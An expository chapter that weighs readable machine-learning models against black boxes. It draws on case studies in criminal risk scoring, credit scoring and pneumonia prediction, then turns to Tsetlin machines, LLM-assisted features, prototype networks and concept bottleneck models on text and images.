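Benchmarks test standard programs on data that somebody else prepared. Advocates of white-box models also rely on a few cases in which researchers worked closely on one kind of decision, such as bail, credit or hospital admission. In most of these cases, a readable model predicted about as well as the models it was compared with, though the significance of that result depends on how strong those other models were.

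### Reoffending in Broward County

The best-known case compares COMPAS with CORELS. Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. They kept the 6,907 records without missing data and predicted who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They split the records into ten parts and trained CORELS ten times, each time holding out a different part for testing. In most rounds, CORELS produced a list that predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no new charge for everyone else. This list is almost the same as the one in the earlier example. In the other rounds, CORELS added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

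On average, the lists classified 66.5% of the test cases correctly, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and Angelino and colleagues followed ProPublica in treating 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the half-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. An even shorter list, using only age and prior offences, was about as accurate.

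The list also helps explain a pattern that ProPublica found in COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The CORELS lists do the same, although they never use race, even when it was available to CORELS. Black defendants in these records were younger on average and had longer criminal histories, so rules about age and prior offences flag more of them. This doesn't prove that COMPAS works the same way or that either model is fair. But with a CORELS list, a defendant's lawyer can see which rule produces the difference and argue against it.

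A readable model that matches COMPAS provides little evidence against neural networks or other complex models, because COMPAS is secret but not known to be complex. Its owner, equivant, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items people usually cite serve to assess a person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote a formula from the company's own guide. It calculates the risk of violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five terms, including age and history of violence, but doesn't give the weights. They add that the company described COMPAS as logistic regression. If so, a short readable model matched a fairly simple hidden one, which gives a court good reason to question what it gains from COMPAS.

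The number of inputs also affects Rudin's argument about typing errors. By Rudin and colleagues' count, the violence score uses at most 26 survey items. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 23% for 26 items, compared with 73% for 130.

Angelino and colleagues also tested black-box models on these records, including random forests and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. However, they used default settings and gave the models only 13 yes-or-no features. Everyone aged 26 to 45 was in a single age group, for example, so a forest could not learn that a 27-year-old is a higher risk than a 44-year-old. The experiment shows that complex models gain little from these coarse features, but it does not test how they would perform with exact ages and full criminal histories.

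The company's main objection to simple rivals is that researchers probably developed and tested one of them, a two-feature model, on the same sample. CORELS, a different model, avoids the worst form of this problem, since Angelino and colleagues tested each list on people whose records were not used to train it. But those people came from the same county and the same two years as the training cases, so a court elsewhere would need to test the list on its own records before using it.

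*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a serious error in the records: ProPublica had removed people it had observed for less than two years if they had not reoffended, but had kept them if they had. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

Removing them has little effect on the accuracy of COMPAS, but it makes predicting that nobody will reoffend much more accurate. In ProPublica's version, that prediction is right 55% of the time, 11 points less than COMPAS. In the corrected version, it is right 64% of the time, so a model that is right 66% of the time does only about two points better. COMPAS still separates higher risks from lower ones to some extent, but a tie at this level of accuracy may show mainly that the records contain little information about who will reoffend. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021)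 warns more generally that datasets of this kind can contain many biases and measurement errors.

A second dataset from Angelino and colleagues covers 29,595 New York police stops in which officers frisked or searched somebody. The models predicted whether the officers would find a weapon. Logistic regression, support vector machines and a boosting method identified the largest share of the weapons but also wrongly flagged the most people. CORELS identified fewer weapons and raised relatively few false alarms. Which model is better depends on how many needless searches a city will accept for each weapon found.

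Courts and hospitals also use points scores, which are often easier to apply than a list of rules. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand. Rudin describes RiskSLIM, a program that learns such scores from data, and shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. For example, it adds one point for having at least two prior arrests, adds another for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a score of 1 means 50% and a score of 2 means 73.1%. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, so a judge can see how much age counts compared with prior arrests.

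### Scorecards and neural networks at Fair Isaac

Credit scoring is a better test against complex models because the companies involved have large datasets and a financial interest in accuracy. At Fair Isaac, Hoadley's scorecard, an additive model, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network. He divided each of its 27 features into ranges and used logistic regression to assign points to each range, for a total of 162 weights. The scorecard also beat a smaller one on data from one, two and three years later, although his colleagues might have expected it to overfit because most scorecards had about 15 features. Hoadley tried adding adjustments for particular groups of customers, but none improved it further.

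He gave no scores, and a network with 2,000 weights is tiny by current standards. The same company, under its newer name FICO, reported a larger test in its 2018 white paper *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*. FICO compared its credit score with a neural network and boosted trees on a nationally representative sample of millions of credit files. All three used the same features to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. The table shows their results for bank cards.

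| Model | KS | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FICO Score 9 | 63.2 | 0.901 |
| Neural network | 63.5 | 0.901 |
| Boosted trees | 64.3 | 0.905 |

KS is the percentage of defaulters a lender would reject minus the percentage of good payers it would reject, at the cutoff where this difference is largest. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 applicants would default, and two lenders each reject the same number of good payers. The lender using boosted trees would reject about 55 more defaulters than the one using the FICO score. The gap is small, though a large bank might still care about it.

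The FICO score consists of 13 scorecards for different groups of people, such as those with short credit histories. Each scorecard typically has 12 to 20 features. FICO estimates that building the scorecards takes about 800 hours, compared with 40 for the boosted trees. Some of that time goes into constraints that keep the score acceptable to customers and regulators. When FICO simulated people paying off card debt, the boosted trees lowered the score for 9.2% of them, while the FICO score never fell.

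These constraints seem to account for most of the accuracy gap in another of FICO's tests, on people whose credit files contain too little information for a normal score. Among those with some record of payment problems, boosted trees had a KS of 20.8, a constrained scorecard had 19.7, and the same scorecard without constraints had 20.6. The scorecard's additive form therefore accounted for only 0.2 points of the gap, and the constraints for 0.9. FICO did not report results for boosted trees with the same constraints, although programs such as XGBoost can impose some of them. Boosted trees might have lost their lead if they had been constrained in the same way.

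FICO sells scorecards, so it had a commercial interest in this result. It also keeps the calculation of its score secret, so its analysts can read the model, but it is a black box to borrowers, as COMPAS is to defendants.

FICO has since reduced the work by building the best black box it can, then fitting scorecards that closely approximate it while experts impose the constraints. The company used this method for a British score and reports that the score's predictive power is close to the black box's. The benchmark study of small models used surrogates in the same way.

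### The 2018 explanation challenge

In 2018 FICO also held a public competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It released about 10,000 applications by American homeowners for credit secured on their homes. Each had 23 features from credit files and a record of whether the applicant later fell at least 90 days behind on payments, as about half did. FICO says it asked for models that were both explainable and highly accurate.

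A team from IBM won, a team from New York University came second, and a Duke University team that included Rudin received a separate recognition award. The judges scored how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to read. The winners therefore did not necessarily have the most accurate models.

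Advocates often tell this as the story of a team that broke the rules. An abstract reproduced on We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* describes the goal as creating a complicated black box and explaining it, and says that one team submitted a fully readable model instead. The Duke team's own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), is more cautious and says only that the challenge did not necessarily ask for a readable model. The three IBM winners, Dash, Günlük and Wei, had also worked on readable models. Their *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) presents a method that learns short sets of rules.

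A later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), compares the Duke model's scores with those of many rivals, some of which appear in the table. Each score is the percentage of test cases predicted correctly, averaged over ten rounds. Chen, Lin and colleagues tested the rivals once with the original features and once with the yes-or-no features they had made for their own model, such as "external risk estimate below 64".

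| Model | Original features | Yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's additive model | – | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Single tree (CART) | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Random forest | 67.9 | 69.7 |
| XGBoost | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4 | 72.2 |

How the data were prepared mattered more than which model was used. With the original features, the readable model seems to beat XGBoost by almost three points and the neural networks by more than five, but when all the models use the same prepared features, its lead over XGBoost and the better networks is under one point and not statistically significant. One probable reason is that the original data use the codes −7, −8 and −9 for different kinds of missing value. A neural network treats these codes as quantities unless they are encoded differently, and the prepared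 data give each code its own feature.

Some of the competing models also look weak. A random forest normally predicts better than a single tree, but here it did worse with both sets of features, which suggests poor settings. The comparison still supports a finding of similar performance. The defer-tree experiments, which used better-trained models, also found little difference between a single tree and XGBoost on home equity credit.

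The Duke model groups the features into ten subscales, such as missed payments and length of credit history. An additive model for each subscale estimates the risk, and a weighted sum combines the ten estimates into a final probability. Constraints ensure, for example, that a longer credit history never raises the predicted risk. Unlike in FICO's test, these constraints did not lower accuracy. In an online tool, one example applicant has a predicted risk of 95.2%, mostly because of missed payments and a short credit history. The user can open either subscale to see the points for every condition.

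The "external risk estimate" is less transparent than the other features because it combines several signs of risk into one number before the model receives it. An applicant can see how many points her estimate of 60 added, but not why it was 60. To make the decision fully readable, a lender would also have to show how the estimate was calculated.

### The asthma pattern in pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a rule-learning method found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the pattern to send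 asthmatics home would have put them in danger.

The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, for instance by removing asthmatic patients and retraining. They still rejected the neural networks because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

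In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of these datasets with GAMs, an early form of the EBM. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352, using 46 features per patient. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days of leaving, using almost 200,000 training cases and 3,956 features. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

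| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair tables | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GAM with pair tables did best on pneumonia and tied with boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include the old neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues report that the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records. That would put the networks at about 0.86, level with the best GAM. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, also describes the networks and the GAM as equally accurate.

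The networks had a much larger lead on the project's other pneumonia dataset, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the networks would rank about 90 more correctly. Advocates seldom mention this result. The gap may reflect the limits of logistic regression more than those of readable models in general, but Caruana and colleagues did not test a GAM on that dataset.

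Even on the first dataset, part of logistic regression's disadvantage came from its inputs. Doctors had divided features such as age into ranges by hand because logistic regression could not learn a curve. When Caruana and colleagues gave their best GAM the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01, most of its 0.014 lead over logistic regression.

The GAM also learned the asthma pattern, and displayed it as a graph that a doctor could redraw or delete. It showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph revealed a fault in the data. It showed nothing unusual between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Somebody had apparently entered every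 normal rate as 0.

Test scores could not have exposed the asthma problem, because hospitals had given the test patients the same special treatment as the training patients. A model that rates asthmatics as low risk therefore scores well on the test, and correcting it may lower its score while making it safer. This is the strongest argument for readable models in these cases, and it means a hospital could sensibly choose one that scored slightly lower on the test.

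The graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but someone with medical knowledge still had to recognise that this was dangerous. An expert can feasibly check the pneumonia model's 56 graphs and tables in this way. The readmission model has 4,456, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. For one high-risk patient, all six were drugs given during the last hospital stay, including several for cancer. A doctor can check such a list for one patient at a time, but a misleading pattern that affects few patients could go unnoticed for years.

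### Manhole fires in New York

In the New York project, Rudin's team compared algorithms on one fixed version of the records and found that their performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved accuracy more, though Rudin gives no figure for the gain. The team discovered, for instance, that some of its assumptions about how the data had arisen were false. The most accurate models it had found by the end were sparse and used features built during the project.

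A readable model also exposed a fault in the pneumonia data, but post-hoc explanations can sometimes expose such faults too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the equipment used rather than the patient's condition. She remarks that a readable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

### Why these cases ended in near ties

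People who develop or promote readable models ran most of these comparisons. Rudin is an author of the CORELS and Duke papers and led the work in New York, Caruana helped to design EBMs, and FICO sells scorecards. The Skeptric blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* objects that advocates of readable models mostly cite their own research, that the strength of the rival models is unclear, and that readable models rarely appear in general machine-learning competitions. The first two objections are fair, but the third is weaker because such competitions usually reward tiny gains in accuracy and give nothing for readability. A researcher who finds that a neural network performs much better also has little reason to publish the case as an argument for readable models.

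The cases also resemble each other in ways that favour readable models. Reoffending, default and death from pneumonia all depend partly on later events that no record contains, so by the noise argument the gaps between models should be small. Experts had also done much of the feature design before the models were trained. FICO's test used features that the company had developed over 25 years, such as the number of months since a serious missed payment. A neural network can sometimes find useful combinations in raw data, but this ability helps less when people have already found them. On the home equity records, turning the original features into yes-or-no conditions raised the two-layer neural network's score by 4.7 points and XGBoost's by 2.3, gains larger than any difference between the leading models afterwards.

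All of these comparisons also predate the tabular foundation models that now lead the benchmarks. A lender relying on the Duke result today would know how its model compares with XGBoost and small neural networks, but not with the strongest black-box model it could use.

Even so, the cases disprove the claim that accurate predictions always require a complex model. A readable model has to match a strong complex model only once to disprove it, and FICO's test on millions of files comes close to such a match. The cases do not support the claim that a readable model is always available. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, but her applications mostly involve tables of meaningful features that people had already prepared. A more demanding test would give the black box a bank's raw transactions or a hospital's full monitoring data, and give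 the readable model only as many hours of expert help as its users could afford.

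## Experiments on text and images

Unlike credit files, photographs and documents don't come with meaningful columns, which makes them harder for white-box learners. *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls such data "raw" and accepts that neural networks have an advantage on it. Researchers have still kept testing rule learners on raw data, especially Tsetlin machines.

### Why pixels and words make poor features

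MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. A clause that requires thirty particular pixels to be white could describe one way of writing a 7 quite well, but the learner would need another clause for the same 7 two pixels further to the right. Photographs also vary in colour, lighting, distance and background.

Words are easier for rule learners to use than pixels because a word like "awful" in a film review is strong evidence on its own. Clauses still miss synonyms that were not in the training data. Rule learners also usually receive a document as a bag of words, which lists the words that occur but not their order, so "not good, just long" and "good, just not long" become identical inputs.

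Neural networks avoid these problems by building their own features. They combine pixels into edges and edges into shapes, and they represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. These features make the networks accurate, but the features have no names, so people can't follow them.

The convolutional Tsetlin machine solves part of the problem with position. Each clause describes a small patch and is true if it matches anywhere in the image. A clause can also include conditions on position, such as "at least ten pixels from the left edge". In tests by Thambawita and colleagues, an ordinary machine with 2,000 weighted clauses per digit classified 98.15% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, and a convolutional one classified 99.11% correctly, reducing the number of mistakes from 185 to 89.

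### Faces and small photographs

Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) tested a convolutional Tsetlin machine on digits and faces in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*. It reached 98.5% accuracy on the MNIST digits with 2,500 clauses shared among all ten digits. The faces came from CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling". The researchers shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and compared each pixel's red, green and blue values with a series of thresholds to get true-or-false features.

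With 25,000 clauses, the Tsetlin machine had an F1 score of 86.56% on CelebA, compared with 88.07% for the neural network ResNet50. Its accuracy was 86.50%, compared with 88.82% for ResNet50, so it made about a fifth more mistakes. This is a good result for a rule learner on colour photographs, but it covers only seven of CelebA's 40 attributes. Shende and colleagues chose those seven because each appears in about half of the faces, and they report that Tsetlin machines perform poorly on rare attributes.

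A follow-up used all 40. Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, trained a standard convolutional machine with 80,000 clauses, and its average F1 score across the attributes was only 55.2%. They then changed the rule that decides which clauses receive feedback. The new version calculates a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, and recalculates it with one clause's output reversed. The clause receives feedback with probability

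P = 1 − e^(−λ|ΔL|)

where ΔL is the difference between the two losses and the user sets λ. The researchers used λ = 25 for the faces. A clause that changes the loss by 0.01 then receives feedback 22% of the time, and one that changes it by 0.1 receives feedback 92% of the time. They chose a loss that gives less weight to the many easy "no" answers, so that rare attributes count for more. The average F1 score rose to 63.9%, and the score for baldness, which appears in 2.3% of the photographs, rose from 30% to 57%.

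These scores don't measure the accuracy gap on the full dataset, because the follow-up includes no neural network and rare attributes lower any model's F1 score. But the 86.56% clearly comes from a much easier task than CelebA as a whole.

ResNet50 also dates from 2015, and newer networks do better. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared networks on ImageNet100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. A simple classifier was right 91.3% of the time with features from ResNet50. With features from Perception Encoder, a newer network, the same kind of classifier was right 96.6% of the time, making about 60% fewer mistakes. A Tsetlin machine that comes close to ResNet50 may therefore still be well behind a current network.

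Tsetlin researchers track their progress on colour images with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships and frogs. *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* (Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo, 2024) reports that the best Tsetlin score was about 61% in 2020 and 75.1% in 2023. Grønningsæter and colleagues raised it to 82.8% with a group of machines that each receive the image after a different kind of processing. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) still lists 82.8% as the record and gives 60% to 70% as the expected score for a single convolutional machine.

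In *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026), the Graph Tsetlin Machine scored 70.28% on CIFAR-10, 3.86 points more than a convolutional Tsetlin machine. But the graph machine received both a black-and-white version of each image and a version with colour thresholds, while the convolutional machine received only the black-and-white one. Granmo and colleagues think the extra input probably explains the gain. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar benchmark with pictures of clothes, the graph machine did slightly worse than the convolutional one.

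Large neural networks passed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 around 2020. The Graph Tsetlin Machine makes about 30 times as many mistakes, and even the record-holding group of Tsetlin machines makes at least 17 times as many. Tapli and colleagues report 92.5% for a neural model on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 kinds of object instead of ten. The labels in such benchmarks have little noise, so the Tsetlin machines' errors come mainly from patterns they failed to learn.

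### Reading a model with thousands of clauses

The model's 25,000 clauses about nine-pixel patches are too many to read, so Shende and colleagues turn them into pictures. For a given photograph and attribute, their program finds the clauses that vote for the attribute and the patches that those clauses match. It draws each clause's colour conditions onto the matching patches, multiplies them by the clause's weight and adds up the results. The picture shows which colours counted and where they were, whereas an ordinary saliency map for ResNet50 shows only which locations counted.

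The pictures come from the model's own calculation, unlike most post-hoc explanations, but they leave a lot out. The method for single photographs omits the clauses that voted against the attribute. Adding the drawings together also hides which conditions had to hold at the same time. A second kind of picture summarises everything the machine has learned about an attribute. Shende and colleagues call it an approximation because the same clause can match in many places.

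Such summaries can still expose faults. In the follow-up with all 40 attributes, the standard machine's picture for "wearing a necktie" concentrated on the face instead of the neck, and its pictures for moustaches, sideburns and goatees were almost the same. The version with the new feedback rule produced distinct pictures for these three attributes and predicted more accurately. A developer could use this information to improve the model, but it would be less useful to someone disputing a single result.

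### Text and graphs

Tsetlin machines do much better on IMDb film reviews than on colour photographs. The task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, and guessing would be right half the time. Thambawita and colleagues got 88.3% accuracy. Shende and colleagues got 85.5% with the standard feedback rule and 88.6% with the new one.

The standard machine's word list gave the surname "greene" the highest possible importance as a sign of a positive review, more than twice that of "wonderfully". A reader can see from this list that the machine had partly memorised names from the training reviews. With the new rule, "wonderfully" rose well above "greene", and "worst" roughly doubled in importance as a negative sign.

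The Graph Tsetlin Machine is meant to restore the word order that a bag of words loses. It treats each word as a point in a network and links it to every other word in the document, labelling each link with its distance and direction. Clauses work in layers. If the first layer of one clause matches the word "not", that clause sends a message along the links to the other words. Another clause can then require the word "good" together with a message from "not" one place to the left. A person can trace the message back to the word that caused it, so the model is still readable in principle, although each extra layer makes the trace longer.

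Granmo and colleagues compared the graph machine with a standard Tsetlin machine and with graph neural networks, which pass messages along links much as the graph machine does but calculate with numbers that have no assigned meaning. The table gives the percentage of test cases each model got right.

| Task | Standard Tsetlin machine | Graph Tsetlin machine | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
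| IMDb film reviews | 84.6 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.7 | 85.2 | 84.2 |
| MPQA opinion phrases | 70.1 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| Product ratings, 0.5% noise | 76.7 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| Product ratings, 20% noise | 20.1 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Virus genomes, five viruses | – | 95.1 | 96.4 |

The graph machine scores within about two points of the neural network on most of these tasks and beats it on Yelp. Links between the parts of the data clearly help, since the standard machine, which lacks them, does far worse on the product ratings. But the neural networks are modest baselines. They were trained from scratch on each dataset, so they lack the main advantage of a language model, which is the knowledge of English it gains from pretraining.

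In another test, the graph machine had to follow instructions such as "Delete the first image. Bring it back in last place" and work out which image ended up in a given position. The dataset contains more than 9,000 phrasings of its three basic actions. After five instructions, the graph machine was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of three older methods. After three instructions, it was right 64.1% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the best of them. The older methods' scores come from a paper published in 2017, before modern language models.

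### Passing a language model's knowledge to a Tsetlin machine

Gao and colleagues try to solve the problem of synonyms by taking knowledge from a language model during training. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, never classifies a document itself. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the dataset and its labels, and breaks each label into more specific reasons. For film reviews, these include "positive due to plot" and "negative due to acting".
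2. For each reason, GPT-4o writes 200 artificial examples. It starts with 50 short, typical ones, then writes 50 with different sentence structures and 100 with new synonyms and phrasings.
3. A simplified Tsetlin machine learns to recognise each reason from these examples. Its clauses can require a word to be present but not to be absent.
4. The program picks out the words that this machine includes most firmly. For "positive due to plot" they include "story", "twist", "engaging" and "script".
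5. The program runs the real documents through the simplified machine, which predicts a reason for each, and adds the corresponding words to the document's features. A standard Tsetlin machine then trains on the original and added words together.

New documents go through the simplified machine in the same way, so predictions no longer need GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. AG News contains news stories on four topics, while R8 and R52 contain Reuters stories on 8 and 52 topics. SST-2 contains short passages from film reviews, and HoC contains biomedical abstracts on different aspects of cancer. The table gives the percentage classified correctly, or an F1 score for HoC. BERT is a neural language model that researchers usually train further on each task.

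| Dataset | Tsetlin machine | With GPT-4o's help | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.3 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| R8 | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| R52 | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 90.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| SST-2 | 75.6 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| HoC | 77.4 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

The method comes close to BERT on every dataset except SST-2, where it makes about two and a half times as many mistakes. SST-2 passages are short, so a single unusual phrase or a "not" can decide the answer, and few other words can offset a misreading. The method narrowly beats BERT on the Reuters stories, but this is weak evidence of its strength because fastText, a much simpler neural method, scored higher than both on R8 and R52.

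The comparison has other weaknesses. Gao and colleagues took the scores of BERT and the ordinary Tsetlin machine from earlier papers instead of running them under the same conditions. Set-up matters a lot here. Ordinary Tsetlin machines have scored 84.6%, 85.5%, 88.3% and 90.6% on IMDb in the papers above, a range four times the 1.5 points that GPT-4o's help appears to add. The researchers also did not test the method with individual steps removed, so nobody knows how much each step contributes. BERT, which dates from 2018, is also a very old standard for a language model in 2026.

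### What remains traceable

Gao and colleagues describe their finished model as fully transparent, but their own examples cast doubt on this. In one, the ordinary machine misclassified the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending" and ignored "crazy" and "twisted" because they were too rare in its training data. The new method added "plot", "twist", "engaging", "storyline" and "writing", none of which appear in the review. A clause that requires "plot", "twist" and "ending" then voted for the correct answer, "positive".

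Of those three words, only "ending" is in the review. An explanation of why the machine called the review positive would therefore describe the calculation exactly but misrepresent the text. Anyone checking the two added words would have to trace them back through the simplified machine and the artificial examples to GPT-4o, and could not follow its reasons for choosing them.

In another, worse example, the method extracts "immune" and "suppression" from the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression". These words activate a clause linking the text to the way cancers evade the immune system. Gao and colleagues present this as a successful correction. It may match the label in the dataset, but the explanation leaves out the word "no". They acknowledge that omitting negated words limits the simplified machine's ability to handle negation.

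*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a language model more openly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes ten yes-or-no features, such as "contains sports-specific terminology". It then judges whether each document has each feature, and logistic regression assigns weights to the answers. The program measures how much accuracy depends on each feature and gives Haiku the results, along with some misclassified documents. Haiku keeps the useful features and replaces the others, for up to 15 rounds.

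The researchers compared this method with logistic regression on individual words and with Haiku choosing the label directly. They used 500 cases per dataset and kept a fifth of them for testing. One dataset was the home equity records from FICO's 2018 challenge, written out as text. Another contained online comments labelled with seven emotions.

| Dataset | Individual words | Haiku's ten features | Haiku alone |
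|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions | 31.3 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Home equity credit | 62.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

With only 100 test cases in each of three rounds, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the larger differences are more reliable. On AG News, replacing each story with the answers to ten questions loses much of the information Haiku can use when given the whole story. On the credit records, Haiku alone did no better than random guessing because it labelled about 81% of applicants as bad risks when only half were. Its ten features worked much better, scoring 69.0%, but the Duke model scored 73.8% in the fuller test described earlier.

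How much a person can check depends on the feature. For the credit records, Haiku proposed thresholds such as "fewer than 15 satisfactory trades". A spreadsheet could apply these without a language model, and the result would be an ordinary white-box model whose features came from a black box. Some of the emotion features are almost as simple, because they list the words to find. Others, such as whether a comment contains a rhetorical question, need judgement. For these, a reader can see Haiku's answer and its weight, but not why Haiku gave that answer.

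This is still more useful than an unexplained label. Someone whose comment the model had classified as angry could see that Haiku had found "hostile address" in it, and dispute that. Butler and colleagues warn that an unreliable language model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and advise developers to measure the accuracy of its answers separately from that of the final predictions.

A language model can also write the rules themselves. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) describes using one to write a decision tree for a table with very few labelled examples. The language model isn't used after the tree is written, so anyone can follow a prediction from the top of the tree to a leaf. They may not know why the model chose a particular threshold, but they can test it on new cases. For someone contesting a decision, the origin of a rule matters less than whether a black box still supplies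 its inputs.

### Prototypes and named concepts

*Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the stronger claim that even on the most challenging vision benchmarks, researchers have designed methods that "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability". The methods it cites, many of them prototype networks, are neural networks with a readable final stage rather than rule learners.

A prototype network first uses an ordinary neural network to turn each region of an image into a list of numbers. It compares these lists with stored prototypes, each of which corresponds to a patch from a training photograph. The score for a class is

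w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the image's similarity to one prototype and each w is that prototype's weight. A network might identify a bird as a woodpecker because its head resembles the head of a woodpecker in a training photograph. The user can see both patches and how much the match counted. But the network compares lists of numbers, so the user can't tell whether the colour, the beak or the background made the patches similar.

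*Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes models that people can fully understand from those they can only partly understand. It prefers fully understandable models for tables but considers partly understandable ones sufficient for photographs, since nobody would be helped by learning that a model relied on a few individual pixels. This is reasonable, but it gives "interpretable" a different meaning for each kind of data. A prototype network, like the foundation models that average past outcomes, traces its predictions to past cases and not to named features, so it isn't a white-box model.

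The accuracy claim holds only sometimes. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) compares prototype networks with the black-box networks they are built on. The scores are percentages correct, averaged across classes.

| Underlying network | Black box | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.1 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.0 | 80.5 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weaker networks but lowered that of the strongest, DenseNet, by 3.5 points. The black-box DenseNet was the most accurate model, and the best prototype network made about a fifth more mistakes than it did.

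The claim also relies on another kind of neural network, the concept bottleneck model. These models estimate how strongly an image shows each of a list of named concepts, such as "has wings" or "red feathers", then classify the image from those estimates alone. A user could in principle correct a wrong estimate and see the prediction change.

Tapli and colleagues found a serious flaw in several recent versions. They replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, and the models still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 photographs correctly. The explanation is simple algebra. These models multiply the network's features f(x) by one table of numbers to get the concepts, then multiply the concepts by another table to get the classes:

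W₂(W₁f(x)) = (W₂W₁)f(x) = Wf(x)

The two tables are equivalent to a single table that skips the concepts. Suppose the network produces two numbers, a and b, and the model defines "has wings" as a + b and "red feathers" as a − b. Adding the two concepts gives 2a and subtracting them gives 2b, so the classifier can recover both numbers whatever the concepts are called, and the names don't explain the prediction.

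Adding a non-linear step before the concepts prevents this shortcut. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. Accuracy was still near 60%, compared with 1% for random guessing, so a lot of information must be passing through concepts whose names mean nothing, a problem researchers call leakage. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a faithful explanation: the model must detect its concepts correctly, and each concept must carry only the information its name implies. The words that Gao and colleagues add to documents fail the same conditions, since the feature "plot" can be true of a review that never mentions the plot.

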